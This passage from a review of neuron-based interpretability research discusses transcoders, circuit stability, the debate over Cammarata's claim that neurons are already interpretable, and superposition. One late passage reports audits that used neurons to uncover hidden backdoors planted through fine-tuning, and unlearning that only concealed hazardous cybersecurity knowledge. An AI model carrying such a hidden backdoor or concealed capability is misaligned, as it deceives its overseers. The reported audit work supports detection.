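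Neurons also did well at detecting concepts. On Kantamneni's 113 datasets, the researchers chose the single best unit for each concept and measured its AUC, the chance that the unit ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071.

The datasets on which transcoders did better were mostly about pairs of words. The researchers therefore collected 1,500 common pairs such as "social security" and tested whether a unit could distinguish the pair from either word without the other. In Gemma 3 4B, the best latent's strongest example contained the right pair for 75.6% of pairs, compared with 0% for neurons. Yet a classifier that used eight neurons reached an average AUC of at least 0.98 in each of the first six layers. The neurons jointly carry the information, as in a population code, but no single neuron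 stands for the pair.

The size of this advantage depends on the model and how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder with nested dictionaries and 2.6% for an ordinary one. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the specialised neurons reached 20.1% without a transcoder. Mixture-of-experts models have far more neurons, so rare features may not have to share neurons as often.

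To compare how readable neurons and transcoder latents are, the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a new passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with latents when all the passages came from the strongest activations. When the passages came from the full range of activations, it was noticeably less accurate with neurons. Short descriptions of neurons therefore tend to be accurate only for their strongest activations.

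A case study of the word "red" shows what a transcoder can do about this. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. The first responds to "red" but also to "transparent", the second to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder has a latent whose strongest activations are all for "red". Its output direction is close to

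0.68 × first neuron + 0.38 × second neuron + smaller amounts of two others

This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the latent's output direction, versus 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Here the transcoder seems to have turned a small population code into one readable unit, and a simple rule connects the two. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, since it comes from one prompt and one transcoder.

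Neuron features made up a smaller share of the attribution graphs in early layers than in late ones. They were at most 33% of the units in the first third of each model's layers, and often far less, but usually over 40% in the last third. The word pairs also come from early layers. This would fit a model that combines tokens into many rare phrases there and has too few neurons to give each phrase its own.

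### Known circuits seen both ways

The comparison is more concrete in two circuits that other researchers had already studied. Gurnee and colleagues had found latents in Claude that each fire for a certain range of characters in a line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight latents with clear peaks of this kind, and seven of them followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. A looser search of all layers found 142 such latents, but only 27 were neuron features. So at least some of the units that cover the counting curve are ordinary neurons.

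For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 87 transcoder latents that write to the subspace used by Feucht's 28 neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 did not. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The researchers regard the 24 as by-products of training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the 24 seem to contribute to addition once the 63 are removed.

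Shabalin and Piotrowski also used neurons to change a model's behaviour. Gemma 3 27B often writes as if distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers traced 41 neurons involved in this and multiplied their output vectors by −4. The share of conversations that another model rated as distressed fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two tests of general ability did not change.

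### How stable are neuron circuits?

A circuit that works on one set of sentences may not describe how the model handles a task in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored units with both RelP and a version of integrated gradients, and took the highest-scoring 10% as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. They compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons.

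They then measured the share of each example's circuit that consisted of units appearing in at least half the examples. They also removed these shared units and compared the damage to the task with the average damage from removing another task's shared units.

| Units and scoring method | Share that recurs | Extra damage to own task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
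| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components vary little between examples, but they also vary little between tasks, so they are of little use for explaining how the model does any particular task. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next. The exception was the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence, where removing the shared neurons did not affect accuracy.

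The low share of recurring neurons is compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement. A circuit containing 10% of the neurons in these models has at least 22,900, so even 3.9% of it is about 900 neurons. Arora's team also chose neurons by their average score over sentences with the same structure, which favours neurons that recur. But Li and Subramani found that neurons recurred far less than larger components at every circuit size they tried, down to 1% of units, so weakly involved neurons at the bottom of the ranking probably don't fully explain the low share.

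Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of neurons didn't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The scoring method also made a large difference. For the same task, the neuron circuits found with RelP and with integrated gradients shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons. A list of neurons that passes an ablation test is therefore one of several possible lists, and a different scoring method may well produce another.

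## The dispute over whether polysemantic neurons were misread, autumn 2026

Nick Cammarata co-wrote "Zoom In", a 2020 article that used two examples from InceptionV1 as evidence that networks mix unrelated features: a unit for both cats and cars, and a circuit leading from cars to dogs. He now believes both examples were mistakes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the early evidence, that most neurons in current language models have a describable job, and that researchers can study them directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

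The essay appeared in October and drew attention well beyond the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

Cammarata contrasts two explanations for neurons that seem to serve several functions. In the superposition account, as he describes it, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they don't interfere. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so knowing which features share a neuron reveals almost nothing. In his own account, the features that share a neuron are related, and a careful observer can find out how.

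His version of the superposition account is narrower than the published theory. In Elhage's toy models, correlations in the data influenced which features shared a neuron. Sensible groupings are therefore evidence against features being packed arbitrarily, but not necessarily against superposition, which concerns the number of features relative to the number of dimensions they share.

### The cat-and-car unit and the dog units

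Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, lists fox faces, flames and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat among the images that activate the unit. Round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it.

Olah's team had rejected the idea of a shared visual property because the images the team generated to activate the unit contained whiskers, fur and shiny car bonnets. Cammarata blames the method, arguing that the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that a program searching for the strongest activation tends to add fur and whiskers even if the unit would activate without them. According to Leiphone, he generated new images under a constraint that keeps them closer to how real photographs activate the unit, and also studied what suppresses it.

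A detector for only cats and cars should not respond to fireboats, so the new description explains more than the old one. But V shapes are common, and someone looking for one can find it in many photographs. A stricter test would use plain drawings of V shapes, or photographs of cats altered to have rounder faces but the same fur. Olah's team tested its curve detectors on artificial curves in a similar way.

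In the other example, a car unit had its strongest outgoing connections to units that seemed to detect dogs. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team traced the signal, removed connections, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The images that activate these units most strongly show dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars. The car signal passes through these units to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

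If the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog units, a later part of it would have to recover the feature. Cammarata says that nothing does, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. This is a serious problem for the original example, but other arguments for superposition, such as the toy models, don't depend on it.

### Retrained and squeezed networks

Early researchers could interpret almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames an old design whose deep layers trained poorly, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. He trained a network of about the same size on the same data, but with modern improvements, and judged 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, meaning that each block adds its output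 to a running sum, as in a transformer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller ones had units for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

The contrast between "almost none" and 99% reflects a change of method as well as a change of network, since Leiphone reports that the new tools also made the original InceptionV1 much easier to interpret. Residual connections can't fully explain the contrast, since people in Colin's experiments were wrong about ResNet50's units more than a fifth of the time, even though ResNet50 has residual connections.

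In another experiment, Cammarata tested what happens when units are scarce by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer had no residual connection through which information could bypass it. Leiphone describes the result as ten readable units with broader roles. One responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

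The experiment is good evidence that a shortage of units doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures, but superposition theory doesn't predict that it always will. In the toy models, features that were active most of the time did not share dimensions, however few dimensions there were. Curves are also common, occurring in nearly every photograph. The theory predicts mixing mainly among rare features, such as the names of people and towns in text, so a language model layer with too few units would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

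According to Leiphone, he also found that a sparse autoencoder's latents responded several times more broadly than the original units. This suggests that the autoencoder may create some of the disorder it seems to reveal. In Bricken's one-layer language model, by contrast, the median latent was far easier to interpret than the median neuron.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls his alternative recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function, extends it to something related, and then extends the new function in the same way. His main example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

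The chains can be longer in image networks. Leiphone describes a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers whose responses spread to other yellow things, round objects and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli.

A chain with enough steps can connect almost any two things, so recursive generalization has to predict something that a random mixture wouldn't. The intermediate steps should also activate the neuron, and they should appear in the right order during training. Cammarata says that he watched neurons grow in this way, and that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable units, they began responding to things close to what they already responded to. A better test would be to predict a neuron's next extension before it appears.

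If related features end up together for a reason, separately trained models should form some of the same groups. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic structure transfers between language models with different architectures and training. They conclude that superposition is not random, but describe the associations behind it as "stable yet-not-fully-intelligible". Their result supports Cammarata's claim that the groupings aren't arbitrary more than it supports his claim that people can understand them.

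Even when the inputs a neuron responds to are related, its activation alone may not show which one was present. When the "iy" neuron has an activation of 2, later layers receive the same output vector from the neuron whether the text contained "diy" or "do it yourself". Where the difference matters, both later layers and researchers have to get that information from other neurons.

### Nine out of ten poles

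For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each gated neuron has a positive and a negative pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, his team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related extensions, and about 7% have two related jobs. The team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. It found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

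Counting poles makes sense for gated neurons, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. The neuron in Arora's study that was positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian words could count as two readable poles. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. DeepTech warns against comparing the two figures, because the models, tools and standards all differ.

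The newer figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He says that including such activations mostly adds related topics rather than making a readable neuron unreadable. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

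His tools could also make a neuron look more mixed than it was. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the text before the activation.

DeepTech describes a test in which one AI agent described a neuron and another, which couldn't see the neuron's activations, wrote new text based on that description. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of texts on similar subjects that were not meant to. The 76% covers only descriptions the team could properly evaluate. The test is still much better than a list of top examples, because a description that is too broad or too narrow would produce errors.

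### Strong activations and modes

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first tested how much the weak activations matter. In each layer, the experts that the model selects for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When they kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

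This partly answers the complaint that descriptions of neurons cover only their strongest activations, because those activations seem to account for most of the neurons' effect. But a small average drop in performance can hide a large drop on some kinds of input, as it did when Zhou's team removed single units from an image classifier. The weak activations of language-model neurons could similarly matter for a few kinds of text.

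Tigges and colleagues then asked what a neuron is for, rather than what it responds to. Each time a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, and they called this a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others had a few modes.

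Weighting modes by their effect is reasonable for a general description of a model, but it hides rare modes, which an investigator looking for unusual behaviour may care about. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping can make almost any data look tidy, so the researchers also used random directions as a baseline. This is the right comparison for testing whether the neuron axes are special, and *Network Dissection* made a similar one for image networks. But a random baseline doesn't test whether neurons are easier to interpret than directions fitted to the data. In image networks, Colin et al. and Dey et al. both found the fitted directions easier to interpret.

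### How well the descriptions predict

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. The subject may also be rare. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly select 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but it would also select 495 of the others, so only 16% of its selections would be right.

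A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, replaced its activations with simulated ones, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. At high activations, the simulation typically achieved 73% of the largest reduction possible in the test. Unlike detection, this tests whether a description captures the part of a neuron's behaviour that the model uses.

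Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly. But such text can't reveal a second function that the description omits, because the agents wouldn't have written text for it.

### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its output should be easier to describe than its inputs.

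They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens (Jacobian lens). It averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which turns a vector at that layer into a list of related tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards those gradients. A readout in tokens may also miss parts of a vector that no token expresses.

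One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a neuron's output matters. It adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated passages, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activations are negative in both cases, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

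Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is compatible with much higher estimates of polysemanticity, because a neuron can fire for many unrelated inputs and still add only one recognisable concept each time.

Shone and Dunlap also examined whether the same vector means different things in different layers. If it did, researchers would need a separate dictionary for every layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

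Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Suppose eight neurons each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, which is 3.5 above the next highest. The model gets the answer wrong only if at least four of them are removed. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make each seem unimportant, although each has a clear role. This is a population code made of individually interpretable neurons, much like the one Barlow proposed for the brain.

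### Neurons as detectors and controls

If neurons have meanings, they should be useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did, a better result than SAE latents achieved on AxBench, although the tests were different. Because neurons are already part of the model and don't require labels, they can still be useful when no labelled examples exist.

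Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of original models with those of versions that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden backdoors or other unwanted behaviours. Fine-tuning mostly reused what the neurons already did, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

Other models had gone through "unlearning" meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, sometimes through a mechanism resembling a backdoor, and examining the neurons helped to show how. These applications support the descriptions more strongly than a readability score does, because a wrong description would often have led the researchers to the wrong neuron.

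### A smaller share, but more neurons

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models (those without experts).

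| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover very different ranges of size, which explains part of the difference between them. At the same rates, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the number of neurons about 4.5-fold in Gemma 3 and 1.7-fold in Granite. Larger models also usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase and a slightly stricter limit for them.

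Whether this counts against Goodfire depends on what "clean" means. Each neuron in a larger model may be easier to describe, as Dravid's matched neurons suggest, but fully explaining a single prediction takes more neurons, and nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token. Small circuits, such as the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, avoid this problem only because they explain one narrow choice.

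inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that stays on for every token. With these neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

Dividing a model into experts may itself make neurons look more selective. A component called the router chooses the experts for each token. If an expert receives mostly program code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code partly because they receive little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the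 token itself.

### Neurons that make sense in a model that doesn't

Some critics thought the essay promised far too much. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

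Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. A neuron's description covers when it fires and what it adds, but explaining a calculation also requires knowing how neurons are connected and how attention heads move information between tokens. Similarly, a person could know most words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal argument written in it. Potts's objection is less convincing after the November papers, because a set of neurons that already works for steering and auditing makes at least some problems easier.

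The results may also depend on the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for when a model does something unexpected. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, random strings of words, system prompts, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's comparison with random text doesn't meet that standard, although Shone and Dunlap's experiments on hidden behaviours come closer.

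### What counts as one thing

Much of the disagreement concerns how broad a concept can be before it stops being one concept. The same neuron can get different verdicts:

| Neuron | Looks mixed if one considers | Looks like one thing if one considers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat-and-car unit | Types of object | Shape |
| "iy" neuron | Letters or meaning alone | The chain of extensions |
| "John" neuron | Subjects of the passages | The word it adds |
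| Titanic neuron | Its full range of activations | Its strongest activations |

None of these choices is obviously wrong. Feucht's neuron for sums ending in 3 also looked mixed until someone considered the right variable. Tigges and colleagues respond by giving priority to a neuron's role in circuits over the similarity of the texts. The decision then depends less on human categories, but researchers still have to decide how different two subcircuits must be to count as separate modes.

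Predicting a unit's activations accurately isn't enough to show that it represents a single concept. The description "fires for cats and for the fronts of cars" might predict the activations perfectly even if the unit represented two separate concepts. If the unit really detects V shapes, "V shape" should be shorter than a list of everything known to activate it, and should also predict that it fires for objects missing from the list, such as fireboats.

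Cammarata doesn't think much depends on a single score and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it. He thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. That is reasonable, but the 90% figure made the essay's claim so striking, and it came from his own team's preliminary audits. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the figure.

### Is superposition only in the residual stream?

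Even if most neurons have a single job, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer superposes features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She restricts the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features. She gives four reasons of varying strength.

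Her first argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In theory it doesn't have to. Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features with a number of neurons that grows only roughly as m^(2/3). Eight times as many features form about 64 times as many pairs but need only about four times as many neurons. The construction works even if the input features are themselves in superposition, though it requires that few of them are active at once.

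Designing a construction by hand doesn't show that training would find it. One toy model seemed to have learned something similar, computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the model's training targets accidentally included a mixture of the inputs. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed it. This supports Linsefors's position, but only by removing one piece of evidence against it.

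Her second reason, and her strongest, is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons in 32 layers add to the same 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons for each coordinate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, likewise attribute interference to features having to pass through the narrow residual stream. But they also regard the neurons as polysemantic, so they agree with only half of her position.

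In early layers of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found no single neuron that could reliably distinguish a pair such as "social security" from its separate words, although eight neurons together could. There are far more common word pairs than neurons in a layer, so if neurons share features anywhere, one would expect them to do so here. A greater need for sharing in early layers doesn't rule out some need for it in other layers.

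Linsefors's third reason is that correcting the errors from interference would probably not be worthwhile, because neurons that remove noise can't do as much other work. But there are signs that models do correct errors. GPT-2 has activation plateaus, regions where small changes to its activations hardly affect the output. The interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* suggests that they may exist to suppress noise from superposition. This doesn't contradict Linsefors if the noise comes from the residual stream. A neuron with a threshold of 0.3 doesn't respond to interference of 0.2 but still responds to a feature of strength 1, so a cleanly tuned neuron can remove noise that superposition causes elsewhere.

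Her fourth reason is that VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting up weights, found fewer live components in the MLP layers than there are MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and VPD found only 9,972 live components in the MLP and attention layers combined. If the neurons were computing many more features than there are neurons, we would expect more components.

But this is one small model, and a long enough search for damaging combinations can still break its decomposition. The number of components doesn't show that neurons are the right units either. If each neuron were a separate unit, there should be at least 12,288 components for the neurons' output weights alone. With fewer, some components must cover several neurons, unless many neurons do almost nothing.

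Linsefors also addresses how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest one way. If each fact depends on a combination of neurons, each with its own meaning, the model can reuse the same neurons for many facts. A thousand neurons form more than 166 million groups of three. Not every group could stand for a separate fact, because the model also needs weights that connect each group to the right answer. But the number of neurons doesn't by itself limit the model to one fact per neuron, even if each neuron has only one meaning.
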